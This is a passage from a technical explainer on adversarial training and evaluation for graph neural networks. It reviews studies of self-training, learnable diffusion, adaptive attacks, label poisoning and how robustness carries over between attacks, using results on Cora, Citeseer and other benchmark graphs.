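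E is the average over the larger graphs that could arrive. The saved copy contains no links for the new nodes, so the model cannot restore those links, and neither proposition holds. To keep this average low, the model needs a rule that works on nodes it has never processed.

A saved copy of the training graph still helps somewhat here, because it can be used to undo changes to links between two training nodes. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) note this in *EvA*, so their attack concentrates on links with at least one end among the nodes under attack.

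A model can also become perfectly robust to edge changes by ignoring the edges, but this normally lowers accuracy (by about 24 percentage points on Cora, compared with a GCN). The loss shows up in an inductive test but may not in a transductive one, because there the model can learn from the neighbours during training and ignore them later.

### Four ways of training a GCN on Cora

Self-training gives a model much of the information it would get from a stored copy of the clean graph, although no earlier defence actually stored one. The second model learns from pseudo-labels for the test nodes, which the first model computed before the attack.

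Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, self-training, and self-training combined with adversarial training. For adversarial training, they used projected gradient descent attacks with a budget of 10% of the edges. They then attacked the finished models.

Self-training produced most of the gain in robust accuracy. Adding adversarial training to self-training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could leave the model less robust than ordinary training did. The same pattern appeared with other network designs, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer.

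They do not explain why adversarial training alone can do harm, but the training attack may have been too strong for so few labels. If it could change 10% of all Cora's links, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, it had about 543 changes to use against 140 labelled papers. That is nearly four changes per labelled paper, and the average paper has only about four links. The model would then learn from papers after the attack had changed most of their neighbourhoods. With pseudo-labels, the same 543 changes are spread over 2,708 papers.

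Leaked information about the test nodes can't be the only reason self-training helps, although Gosch and colleagues attribute the benefit to it. In their later inductive experiments, the test nodes had no pseudo-labels, and self-training alone still raised a GCN's robust accuracy on Cora from 47.9% to 57.3% under an attack with a 25% budget. Adding adversarial training raised it by one more point. Some of the benefit of self-training probably comes from having many more labels to learn from. Self-training is therefore a useful defence in its own right, and earlier work wrongly credited its effect to adversarial training.

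### A network that can adjust how much its neighbours count

A GCN has little control over how much weight it gives to a node's links. Retraining changes the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ but not Â, which determines a harmful new neighbour's share of a paper's sum.

Learnable diffusion removes this restriction. The design that Gosch and colleagues used most, GPRGNN (generalised PageRank graph neural network), computes

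Z = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ_K Â^K H )

H holds class scores that a small two-layer network calculates from each node's features alone. Multiplying H by Â k times mixes in scores from nodes up to k links away, and the coefficient γ_k sets how much that mixture counts. Training adjusts the coefficients, which can become negative, along with the other weights. K was 10 in these experiments.

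If γ₀ is 1 and every other coefficient is 0, the network ignores the graph. If only γ₁ is nonzero, it mixes information once, as a single GCN layer does. APPNP is a useful comparison because it has the same structure as GPRGNN but uses fixed coefficients.

The invented model from the earlier sections is a small example of learnable diffusion, with γ₀ = 1 − β and γ₁ = β. Retraining it on a perturbed graph lowered β, which reduced the influence of a harmful neighbour. A GCN has no weight that directly controls this influence.

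### Near-perfect robustness by memorising pseudo-labels

This flexibility also makes the flaw in the transductive test easy to see. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on Cora with Xu and colleagues' method, using pseudo-labels for the test nodes and a training attack that could change as many links as the graph contains. The model was 82.0% accurate on the clean graph, and four different attacks with the same budget lowered its accuracy only to between 80.6% and 81.7%. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to no lower than 80.9% on Cora-ML, and from 71.8% to no lower than 71.0% on Citeseer. A GCN trained the same way lost accuracy quickly as the attacks grew stronger.

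A model that loses almost no accuracy when an attacker can rewrite the whole graph is evidently not using the graph. It is still far more accurate than a network trained only on the features of 140 labelled papers, because it was trained on a pseudo-label for every test paper and has memorised which features go with which pseudo-label.

Nodes v and w from the invented model illustrate this. Both belong to class A, but w has feature −0.5 and can be classified correctly only by using its neighbours, while v has feature 0.5 and a harmful added neighbour. With that neighbour present, no single value of β classified both nodes correctly. Suppose a first model with β = 0.8 labels both correctly on the clean graph. A second model can learn from those labels that features 0.5 and −0.5 both mean class A, and set β to 0. It then classifies v and w correctly whatever the attacker does to their links.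 It would misclassify a new node from the other class with feature −0.5, but a transductive test contains no new nodes. On Cora, the network can use 1,433 word features to tell individual papers apart.

### What remained when the test nodes were new

Gosch and colleagues then repeated the training with the test nodes removed from the graph. For the smaller citation networks, they labelled 20 training nodes per class, set aside another 20 per class for validation and 10% of all nodes for testing, and used the rest as unlabelled training nodes. Self-training therefore gave pseudo-labels only to nodes outside the test set.

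The model first trained on the clean graph for ten steps. Each later step ran a new 20-step attack on the current model, then updated the weights once on the resulting graph. The developers also attacked the validation nodes during training and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss under attack. For the final test, they attacked each finished model for at least 400 steps, so every model faced changes chosen specifically for it.

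The table gives robust accuracy under LR-BCD, the attack with both global and local budgets. Training used a budget of 20% and testing used 25%, both measured against the links of the nodes under attack. On Cora-ML, where the average node has 5.68 links, the 25% budget is about 0.7 changes per test node.

| Network | Ordinary GCN | Ordinary GPRGNN | GPRGNN with self-training | GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training |
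|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Citeseer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| Pubmed | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% |

On Cora-ML, the total gain over an ordinary GCN is 25.9 percentage points. Switching from GCN to GPRGNN accounts for 8.5, self-training for another 8.5, and adversarial training for 8.9. A reader who compared only the ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GPRGNN would credit adversarial training with 17.4 points, about twice its share, because that difference includes the gain from self-training.

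Adversarial training added 12.9 points on Pubmed and 6.4 on Citeseer, but only 2.4 on Cora. These are averages over three random splits, with standard errors mostly between one and four points, so the gain on Cora could be due to chance.

Adversarial training hardly reduced clean accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 82.5% for the ordinary GCN, 83.5% for the ordinary GPRGNN and 83.3% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN. The attack lowered accuracy by 34.0 points for the GCN and by 8.9 points for the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

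### Does the network or the training deserve the credit?

The shares above depend on the order of the changes, because adversarial training helps some networks more than others. The next table gives robust accuracy on Cora-ML for five designs under the same LR-BCD attack. GAT, a graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. ChebNetII is a second learnable diffusion model, which combines the powers of the adjacency matrix into a different set of polynomials.

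| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training | Added by adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 48.5% | 55.8% | 59.4% | 3.6 points |
| GAT | 27.1% | 31.5% | 59.2% | 27.7 points |
| APPNP | 55.5% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 2.8 points |
| ChebNetII | 55.5% | 59.3% | 63.5% | 4.2 points |
| GPRGNN | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% | 8.9 points |

With ordinary training, GPRGNN was 8.5 points more robust than a GCN. The gap grew to 15.0 points when both networks used self-training and adversarial training. The network and the training reinforce each other, so it would be misleading to credit either with a single percentage of the gain.

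Comparing GPRGNN with APPNP isolates the effect of the learned coefficients. The two models scored within two points of each other after ordinary training, but adversarial training added 2.8 points to APPNP and 8.9 to GPRGNN. This supports Gosch and colleagues' view that adversarial training had given disappointing results on graphs because the usual networks couldn't adjust how they pass information along edges.

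The other two designs fit this explanation less well. ChebNetII also learns its diffusion but gained only 4.2 points, and on Cora adversarial training made it slightly less robust than self-training alone. GAT gained far more than any other model, but it started so low that it only caught up with the GCN. The ability to adjust neighbours' weights seems to help, but other design features evidently matter too.

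The tables for the citation networks lack two comparisons that would strengthen the evidence. They include no model with adversarial training but without self-training, so they show only what adversarial training adds to self-training. They also include no network that ignores the graph and trains on the same pseudo-labels. Edge attacks could not affect such a network, and with so many pseudo-labels it might be considerably more accurate than one trained on 20 labels per class. If it reached 70% or more on new nodes, the robust accuracies above would look less impressive.

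Some evidence suggests that the adversarially trained GPRGNN still used information from neighbouring nodes. When the training attack had local budgets, the learned coefficients followed a pattern similar to the one from ordinary training. When it had only a global budget, γ₀ and γ₂ dominated, and the coefficients for odd numbers of steps fell close to zero. Two steps can lead from a node to a neighbour and back, so the model trained with only a global budget relied mainly on each node's own information.

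### Squirrel and a large citation network

On Squirrel, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, the gain was smaller and clean accuracy fell. The experiments in the table again used LR-BCD for both training and testing, with budgets of 20% and 25%.

| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 42.0% | 15.8% |
| Ordinary GPRGNN | 40.0% | 28.4% |
| Adversarially trained GPRGNN | 37.8% | 33.8% |

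Changing the network added 12.6 points under attack, and retraining it added 5.4. The standard errors of the last two results under attack are 5.1 and 3.7 points, so three splits are too few to show that retraining helped.

Retraining also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points when there was no attack. If errors matter equally in both cases, the retrained model is the better choice only if attackers alter the graph this heavily at least 29% of the time. On Cora-ML, that threshold is about 1%, because retraining the ordinary GPRGNN lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points without an attack and raised it by 17.4 points under attack.

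Only the experiment on OGB arXiv, a citation network with about 170,000 papers, tests adversarial training on new nodes without self-training, because all the training papers there have labels. Gosch and colleagues trained with a 5% budget. Under an LR-BCD attack with a 10% budget, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 52.3% to 53.5%, while its clean accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.9%. APPNP's accuracy under attack rose more, from 48.4% to 54.0%, while its clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. After adversarial training, APPNP, which has fixed coefficients, was thus slightly more accurate under attack than GPRGNN, which learns them, the reverse of the result on the small networks.

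With only a global budget, adversarial training made GPRGNN less accurate under attack. A version trained against PR-BCD was 52.0% accurate under a PR-BCD attack with the same 5% budget, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary version. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure is responsible, since changing just 1% or 2% of its edges already does a lot of damage. Another possible reason is the lack of self-training, without which adversarial training could also do harm on Cora.

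These experiments do show that the method can run on a graph of this size. One pass of training took about ten seconds and used less than 20 GB of memory, whereas Xu and colleagues' version would have needed several terabytes to store a value for every pair of papers.

### Which earlier results does the critique affect?

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for graph neural networks, all transductive. The critique applies most directly to Xu and colleagues, whose method also used self-training, so their figures don't show how much adversarial training contributed. In the inductive tests with a 25% budget, adversarial training added between 1.0 and 3.6 points to a self-trained GCN on the four small citation networks. This is probably the best available guide to its contribution.

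The list also includes Feng and colleagues' method. Their main result, higher accuracy on clean graphs, still stands because a saved copy of the graph can't improve that accuracy. Their one robustness test used nodes that were present during training, so memorisation may have improved that result.

GraphDefense is not on the list, but it has the same two problems. Wang and colleagues gave a pseudo-label to every node of Cora and Citeseer, including the test nodes, and attacked the same graphs after training. Their reported gain of 28 points on Cora under group attacks therefore combines the effects of self-training and adversarial training.

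In GraphDefense's own comparison, the version with discrete edits also used pseudo-labels but gained only 8 points. Unless the discrete edits did harm, self-training alone contributed at most about 8 points, and the other 20 depended on GraphDefense's stronger training attack. Those 20 points still may not be genuine, because combining a strong training attack with pseudo-labels led GPRGNN to memorise the answers. A GCN is less able to ignore a node's neighbours, so it may have memorised less. Repeating the test with the Cora test nodes absent from training would settle whether the gain is genuine.

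Memorization is less likely to explain the Reddit result if the pseudo-labels covered only posts in the training graph, because the model then had no pseudo-labels to memorize for the test posts.

Chen and colleagues used no pseudo-labels in Global-AT, so self-training can't explain its reductions in attack success. Tang and colleagues' experiments on molecules also avoid the problem because the test molecules were separate from the training molecules.

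### Later experiments

Researchers have accepted the critique more readily than they have changed their tests. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) agrees that the transductive setting is flawed and that many robust and self-trained models exploit it, but it follows earlier studies in using that setting and leaves the more realistic one to future work. Ngo and colleagues (2026) also used a transductive setting for their large comparison of attacks and defences, which included evasion attacks.

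In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), Foth, Gosch and colleagues tested the claim about flexible networks on a different task, recognising fake news from graphs of the users who had shared a story. In a graph transformer, each node can draw on every other node, and the model learns how much weight to give each one. The attacker could insert extra users. Each test story had its own graph, not seen in training, so the model could not have memorised it.

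A GCN gained little from adversarial training on either of the two fake news datasets. Graphormer, a graph transformer that was among the least robust models after ordinary training, gained a lot and ended well ahead of the adversarially trained GCN. This is the same pattern as with GPRGNN, in a setting without the memorisation problem. However, it is not an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors and the tasks differ. The task here was to classify whole graphs under inserted nodes, rather than single nodes under changed edges.

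Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who work in a different group, did adopt inductive tests because of the critique. They replaced gradients with an evolutionary search, which keeps a collection of candidate edge changes, combines the most damaging ones and alters them at random. On average across their experiments, this attack lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best previous attack. It also did more damage to an adversarially trained GCN than PR-BCD did, and more than LR-BCD under local budgets. The 74.4% on Cora-ML is GPRGNN's accuracy under LR-BCD, so a stronger search within the same budget might well lower it.

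## Why can a retrained model fail against a different kind of attack?

Retraining exposes a model only to the perturbed graphs that the training attack finds. A different attack may find harmful graphs unlike any of these.

### One weight and several attacks

In the invented model from the earlier sections, retraining on an added link lowered β, the weight on a node's neighbours, from 0.8 to 0.55. The retrained model classified node v correctly despite the added link, but misclassified it when v lost its link to the +1 neighbour. The table compares these two edits with a third, in which the attacker creates a fake node with a feature of −1.5 and links it to v.

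| Edit | v's score | Score at β = 0.55 | v survives if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a link to a −1 node | 0.5 − 0.83β | +0.04 | β < 0.60 |
| Add a link to the fake node | 0.5 − β | −0.05 | β < 0.50 |
| Delete the link to the +1 neighbour | 0.5 − 1.5β | −0.325 | β < 0.33 |

The retrained model fails against two of the three edits, although each changes only one link. Training on the ordinary added link does little to lower β much below 0.6, and training on nodes that depend on their neighbours raises it again.

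Training on one edit can also protect against another without the reverse being true. If the developer trains on the deletion instead and β falls to 0.3, the model still classifies v correctly after any of the three edits. Training on the most damaging edit protects against the milder ones here because all three lower β.

Resisting an attack on features can instead require a higher β. Suppose a node u in class A has feature 0.5 and two +1 neighbours, and an attacker changes its feature to −1. Its score becomes 2β − 1, so a model classifies u correctly only if β is above 0.5. The original model, with β at 0.8, still classifies u correctly, but the model retrained on deletions misclassifies it, so retraining has created a new weakness.

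Two attacks that are allowed to make the same edits, such as the fast gradient attack and Nettack, can produce different perturbed graphs because they search for edits differently. A model trained on graphs from one attack may therefore be less robust to the other.

### Defence rates against two attacks

Chen and colleagues tested their 2019 defences against both attacks, with one changed link per target. The table gives each defence rate, which is the relative fall in the attack's success rate. Two of the defences, label smoothing and distillation, do not train on any attack. Label smoothing replaces the usual target of zero for each wrong class with a small positive number. Distillation trains a second GCN partly on the softened probabilities of a first one. The last column shows the results of combining both with Global-AT.

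| Network and attack | Label smoothing | Distillation | Global-AT | Target-AT | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pol.Blogs, fast gradient | 25.38% | 20.71% | 24.89% | 62.41% | 23.15% |
| Pol.Blogs, Nettack | 28.93% | 17.36% | 24.15% | 22.39% | 28.99% |
| Cora, fast gradient | 31.07% | 12.37% | 28.59% | 76.26% | 34.43% |
| Cora, Nettack | 20.51% | 18.62% | 21.84% | 12.87% | 22.05% |
| Citeseer, fast gradient | 31.68% | 6.84% | 31.22% | 72.31% | 25.49% |
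| Citeseer, Nettack | 5.72% | 4.29% | 5.27% | 4.45% | 6.36% |

The Pol.Blogs figure for Target-AT under Nettack follows from the average that Chen and colleagues give for the two attacks.

Target-AT, which attacks only the labelled nodes of one class during training, was by far the best defence against the fast gradient attack, but it was worse than Global-AT against Nettack on all three networks. On Cora, its defence rate was 76% against the fast gradient attack and 13% against Nettack. Without a defence, the two attacks' success rates averaged 66% and 49%, so these defence rates would leave them succeeding on about 16% and 43% of targets.

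Target-AT may have trained on the fast gradient attack and learned to resist only that attack. Chen and colleagues did not name the attack they used to choose the training links, but the fast gradient attack is a likely choice because it is their own earlier method. If they used Nettack instead, the model resisted the unfamiliar attack much better than the one it had trained on, which would contradict this explanation.

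Another possible cause of the results on Citeseer is that Nettack was harder to defend against on that network. Every defence scored between 4% and 7% against it, including label smoothing, which had scored almost 32% against the fast gradient attack. Label smoothing doesn't train on an attack, so overfitting to one can't explain its drop. One reason could be that Nettack succeeded on fewer nodes, and those nodes were the most fragile.

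The results on Cora are better evidence of a specific weakness. Target-AT's defence rate fell by 63 percentage points, compared with 11 for label smoothing and 7 for Global-AT, while distillation did better against Nettack.

Training on links chosen by one attack does not seem enough to cause the gap. Global-AT also trains on such links, but its defence rate on Pol.Blogs was almost the same for both attacks.

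The difference may arise because only nodes of the protected class have altered links in Target-AT's training graph, which makes an altered link a clue to the class. A model could learn to recognise the links that one attack typically adds and predict the protected class whenever they appear. It would then do very well against that attack but gain little against another. In Global-AT, nodes of every class have altered links, so the clue is much weaker.

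Chen and colleagues' confidence measurements give this idea some support. On Cora, the Target-AT model's confidence in the correct class rose by an average of 0.60 after the fast gradient attack and fell by 0.08 after Nettack. But by the same measure, confidence on Pol.Blogs also rose sharply after Nettack with random edge dropping, even though edge dropping hardly lowered the attack's success rate. The measure or its sign may therefore be unreliable.

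Chen and colleagues also made perturbed graphs using the defended GCNs and checked whether these graphs misled other programs that look for communities. They used two very small networks, one of 105 books on politics and one of 62 dolphins. Target-AT's average defence rate was 63% against the fast gradient attack and 59% against Nettack on the books, and 58% and 62% on the dolphins, so there was no consistent gap between the attacks. The programs that made the final predictions had not been retrained, so this experiment doesn't test whether a retrained model fails against a different kind of attack. One row of results is also nearly identical for the two networks, which suggests a copying error.

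The results show that a defence rate against one attack can be a very poor guide to the rate against another, but they do not show why. Retraining the same GCN separately on each attack and testing both versions against both attacks would show why.

### Attacking the defended model itself

An attack can also fail because the attacker designed it for another model. Suppose an attacker chooses the added link for v when β is 0.8 and then uses it on the retrained model. The attack fails, so retraining looks like a complete success, but an attacker who tries every edit on the retrained model finds that the deletion still works.

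Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, argued that researchers should test every defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defended model. An attack can only give an upper limit on robustness, since a better one might do more damage. A weak attack therefore makes any defence look good. They cited an earlier study on images, which had broken seven of nine defences that hid the gradients attackers relied on. Hiding gradients doesn't help against an attacker who can find harmful changes without them. Chen and colleagues designed label smoothing and distillation partly to hide gradients, so the same concern applies to both.

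Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for graph neural networks and found that almost nobody had tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence. Researchers usually perturbed graphs to attack an ordinary GCN, then reused those graphs on the defended model. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven popular defences before running any experiments and attacked each one using full knowledge of how it worked. They measured robustness over a range of attack budgets, and for attacks on the whole graph they counted only the accuracy above that of a network that ignores the graph. On average, adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40%. Nearly half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as one.

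One of the seven defenses was Wu and colleagues' method of deleting links between papers with no words in common. The adaptive attack is limited to links that this filter would keep, and it took about half an hour to develop.

Another defence, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its largest patterns. This removes most of the links that Nettack adds. Ordinary gradients are unstable for this defence because a small change to the graph can greatly alter the calculation behind the simplification. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead estimated how much of each new link would remain after the simplification, and weighted the link's gradient by that estimate. They spent about three days on the attack, which lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to less than 24% by changing 2% of the links.

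Different defences failed against different edits. Adding links to well-connected nodes was especially effective against SVD-GCN, while deleting links was unusually effective against three other defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested each model on the perturbed graphs that had most damaged the other models. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did the most damage to it.

"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" provides a collection of perturbed graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing the test is only weak evidence of robustness. According to the paper, SVD-GCN would pass part of the test if the collection left out the graphs perturbed to attack SVD-GCN. A developer who trained on a fixed collection of perturbed graphs would face the same problem, because the retrained model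 could be vulnerable to edits that harmed none of the earlier models.

### Why the adaptive study left out adversarial training

None of the seven defences was an adversarially trained model, so the 40% figure isn't direct evidence about retraining. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out the ten defences in their survey that they classed as robust training, for three reasons. Adversarial training needs a clean graph to start from, which a victim of poisoning does not have. An adaptive poisoning attack on adversarial training would take a great deal of computation. They also considered adversarial training against edge changes an unsolved problem that needed its own paper, since the reported gains seemed to come from additions such as self-training. Gosch and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later took up this last problem.

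A strong poisoning attack takes a lot of computation because it estimates how each edit to the graph would change the model's final weights, which requires following the edit's effects through all of training. If the attacker improves the poisoned graph over 200 steps and has to repeat the training at each one, the attack would take about 4.2 million gradient computations with Xu and colleagues' method, compared with 40,000 with ordinary training.

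Adaptive evasion attacks are much easier. Adversarial training changes a GCN's weights but doesn't add a filter and isn't designed to hide gradients, so a developer can run a standard attack on the finished model. Xu et al. and Gosch et al. both did this. But most of their attacks were closely related to the ones used in training, so a different search might have found weaknesses that theirs missed.

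One such search, Mujkanovic and colleagues' greedy brute force attack, needs no gradients. It tries every possible link change at the target or its direct neighbours, runs the defended model on each, and keeps the most damaging change. It repeats this until the budget runs out. For a Cora paper with four links, each round takes roughly 13,500 predictions. This was usually their most effective attack on single nodes, and it would work on any retrained model without modification.

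### When the training graph is already poisoned

Adversarial training assumes that the original graph is clean and the attack comes later. If someone has already poisoned the graph, the developer searches for harmful changes starting from the poisoned version. Mujkanovic and colleagues warned that this might reinforce the poisoning, although they did not test it.

The danger is easiest to see with pseudo-labels. Suppose v has no known label, and an attacker deletes its link to the +1 neighbour before training. A first model with β = 0.8 gives v a score of −0.70, so v receives the pseudo-label B even though it belongs to class A.

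The developer now starts adversarial training, treating B as the correct answer. The training attack searches for an edit that moves v away from B and finds that linking v to a +1 node raises v's score to +0.10. But this edit in effect repairs the graph, because it gives v the same kind of neighbourhood it had before the poisoning. The model therefore learns to give the wrong answer on the repaired graph as well.

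The model cannot fully learn this with one weight, because v's score there is 0.5(1 − β), which stays above zero unless β reaches 1. A real network has more ways to fit the wrong label.

Known labels reduce the danger but don't remove it. The model learns the correct class for labelled nodes even if the attacker changed their links. But if the attacker made more edits than the training budget allows, no perturbed graph in training can match the clean one. The poisoned links may also train the model to give neighbours less weight in general, which makes its predictions for other nodes worse.

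### No attack is strongest everywhere

Training on the strongest available attack may not avoid these problems, because the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues suggests that no single attack is the strongest. The table gives the average ranks of two published attacks and their simple baseline against undefended models, where 1 is the most damaging of the seven attacks and 7 the least.

| Attack | Citation networks | Squirrel and Chameleon |
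|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| Fast gradient attack | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| Simple baseline | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack was the strongest attack on the citation networks but the second weakest on Squirrel and Chameleon, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes.

An attack's strength also depended on the model under attack. PR-BCD selected its edits using a GCN as the surrogate model. When the victim was also a GCN, PR-BCD was the strongest evasion attack on Cora and Citeseer at every budget from one to five edits. Against the three other undefended designs, it did no better than the fast gradient attack.

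The ranking of attacks also changed with the defence. On the citation networks, the fast gradient attack had the best average rank against a defence called ElasticGNN, at 2.47, but ranked 5.27 against another called GCN-GARNET. The simple baseline was the least damaging attack in every setting against Wu and colleagues' filter, but the most damaging in 26 of 30 settings against GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features. A defended model may therefore be most vulnerable to an attack that looks too weak to include in training.

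None of the nine defended models was adversarially trained, so the benchmark doesn't show how retraining would change the attacks' ranking. But an attack's rank against an undefended GCN is evidently a poor predictor of its rank against an altered one. If a developer starts with the most damaging attack, another may do more damage once the weights have changed.

The benchmark's ranking of defences should also be read with caution. GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of links between dissimilar nodes, did best on the citation networks, where attacks caused errors on an average of 5.5% of its targets with one edit and 17.6% with five. But when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked GNNGuard and six other defences adaptively, they found that only two others kept some of their robustness. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every link and so recorded no errors under any attack, because Ngo and colleagues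 count errors only among nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand.

Ngo and colleagues ran a version of PR-BCD directly on the defended models and found only small differences from the surrogate version. They left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence because they wanted to represent attackers who don't know which defence they face. Their results are therefore compatible with the 40% drop that Mujkanovic and colleagues found. A standard attack on a filtered model may achieve little if it gets no useful gradients for links that the filter removes.

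### Attacks on features and with fake nodes

So far, most of these attacks only changed links between existing nodes. An attacker may instead edit node features, and making a model more robust to one kind of attack can make it less robust to the other. In the invented model, when β = 0, each prediction depends only on the node's own feature, so edge changes can't affect it but an edit to that feature can. Raising β to 1 makes the prediction depend only on the node's neighbours.

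Mujkanovic and colleagues suggested a real method that corresponds to each extreme. For β = 0, it is a network that ignores the links. For β = 1, it is label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links and ignores features. Neither is a satisfactory defence if the attacker can choose whether to change links or features.

Six of the seven defences in the study were not designed to resist feature attacks. The seventh, SVD-GCN, also simplifies the feature matrix, but in preliminary tests it was not considerably more robust than an ordinary GCN, even though the feature attacks were not adapted to the defence. None of these defences used adversarial training, but a developer who trains only on changed links also leaves feature attacks uncovered.

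Fake nodes combine both threats, because the attacker chooses the new node's features as well as its links. The model with β = 0.55 withstood a new link to an existing −1 node, but not a link to a fake node with feature −1.5. If every real node has a feature between −1 and +1, training on links between existing nodes never includes such a neighbour. The developer can reject features outside the normal range, but fake nodes with ordinary features may still be harmful because the attacker can create as many as the budget permits.

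### Attacks on the training labels

An attacker can also change the training labels. Adversarial training on links treats every training label as true, so if a label has been changed, the model learns to give the wrong answer on perturbed graphs too. Protecting against this requires a training attack that changes labels.

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, proposed such a method, called CoLAT. In their objective, the adversary may change up to k labels:

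min over θ of [ max over ỹ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(G; θ)ᵢ , ỹᵢ ) ]

Here n is the number of labelled nodes, ỹᵢ is the possibly altered label of node i, and the graph G stays fixed. Trying every combination of labels is infeasible, so CoLAT first chooses the nodes and then their new labels:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update a second network, the detector, which gives each node a list of numbers. Its training makes the lists similar for linked nodes with the same label and dissimilar for linked nodes with different labels.
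3. Score each labelled node by how badly it and its neighbours fit this pattern, and select the k nodes with the highest scores.
4. Give each selected node whichever different label most raises the classifier's loss.
5. Repeat with the new labels.

Bissessur and colleagues tested CoLAT against published label attacks that it had not used in training, including NTK, which works with two classes, and SMulti, which works with many. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on correctly labelled test nodes.

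| Training labels | Cora-ML, ordinary | Cora-ML, CoLAT | Citeseer, ordinary | Citeseer, CoLAT | Pubmed, ordinary | Pubmed, CoLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.7% | 83.8% | 74.1% | 74.2% | 79.4% | 81.7% |
| 10% changed by NTK | 64.7% | 77.7% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 69.4% | 77.1% |
| 30% changed by NTK | 46.3% | 53.4% | 33.2% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 76.4% |
| 10% changed by SMulti | 66.7% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 78.4% |
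| 30% changed by SMulti | 35.6% | 67.4% | 41.0% | 59.4% | 49.9% | 71.1% |

CoLAT helped against both attacks, which suggests that protection can carry over from a training attack to others that alter the same part of the data. The gain still depended on the attack. With 30% of Cora-ML's labels changed, it was 32 percentage points against SMulti and 7 against NTK.

Correcting the poisoned labels can't fully explain why CoLAT works. In one run on Cora-ML, SMulti had changed 28 labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them, moved 7 to other wrong classes and changed 13 labels that had been correct. Test accuracy improved by 12 percentage points even though the number of wrong labels rose from 28 to 31. Continually changing the labels may prevent the classifier from fitting any particular mistake too closely.

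A further test supports this. With 20% of labels changed by SMulti, Bissessur and colleagues used the detector once to change suspicious labels and then trained normally. This raised accuracy by about 8 points, while full CoLAT raised it by about 25.

CoLAT depends on neighbours sharing a class, and in the Actor network they often don't. With unaltered labels, CoLAT was slightly less accurate on Actor than ordinary training, at 27.8% compared with 29.4%. It was also slightly less accurate when the NTK attack changed 10% of the labels, but about 4 points more accurate when the SMulti attack changed the same share.

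The attacks in these tests relied on simplified models of a graph neural network and did not account for CoLAT. An adaptive attacker could change the labels of a cluster of linked nodes to the same wrong class, so that each label matched its neighbours'. The detector would then be less likely to select them. CoLAT also trains on a fixed graph, so it gives no specific protection against changed links.

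### Training on several attacks at once

The natural remedy is to train against several attacks. A developer can average the model's loss over all of them, or run them all at each step and train on the most damaging one. The second approach protects better against the worst case but may neglect attacks that are only slightly weaker.

Neither approach works if resisting the attacks requires incompatible parameter values. In the invented example, v is classified correctly after the deletion only if β is below 0.33, and u is classified correctly after the feature change only if β is above 0.5. Training on both attacks would therefore leave at least one node misclassified. A network with more weights might classify both correctly, for example by learning which combinations of features and neighbours are suspicious, but training would have to find such a solution.

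A retrained model can still fail against a different kind of attack when adversarial training is combined with other defences. Chen and colleagues added label smoothing and distillation to Global-AT, but the combined method's defence rate on Citeseer was 25% against the fast gradient attack and only 6% against Nettack.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with graph prompts comes closer to testing whether robustness carries over to a different attack. Training the prompts on changes to edges and features together made the model more robust to a combined attack, which suggests that a model can learn to handle two kinds of change at once. But the same projected gradient method produced the changes in training and in the test, so the result doesn't show protection against attacks that use a different search method.

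Testing whether mixed training closes the gap requires an attack left out of the mixture. For instance, a developer could train one GCN on the fast gradient attack, another on Nettack and a third on both, with the same total number of perturbed graphs for each. Running the greedy brute force attack on all three models would then show whether variety had made the third more robust in general or only against the attacks it was trained on.

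## How many changed edges should the training attack be allowed?

A developer who trains on perturbed graphs has to choose the attack's budget, which is the number of edges it may change. If the budget is too small, the model never trains on anything like a larger attack. If it is too large, the training graphs contain so many harmful links that the model learns to disregard neighbours. Changing many edges can also change a node's correct class, and the model then learns the wrong class.

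### Training on one added link and facing two

In the invented model from the earlier sections, training on one added link lowered β, the weight on a node's neighbours, from 0.8 to 0.55. Node v then scored +0.04 with the added link in place. If an attacker adds another link to a −1 node, the mean of v's neighbours falls from −1/3 to −1/2, and the score becomes

0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × (−0.5) = −0.05

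so the retrained model misclassifies v. In general, after n added links the neighbours' mean is −n/(n + 2), and v keeps its class only if β is below (n + 2)/(3n + 2).

| Links added to −1 nodes | v keeps its class if β is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
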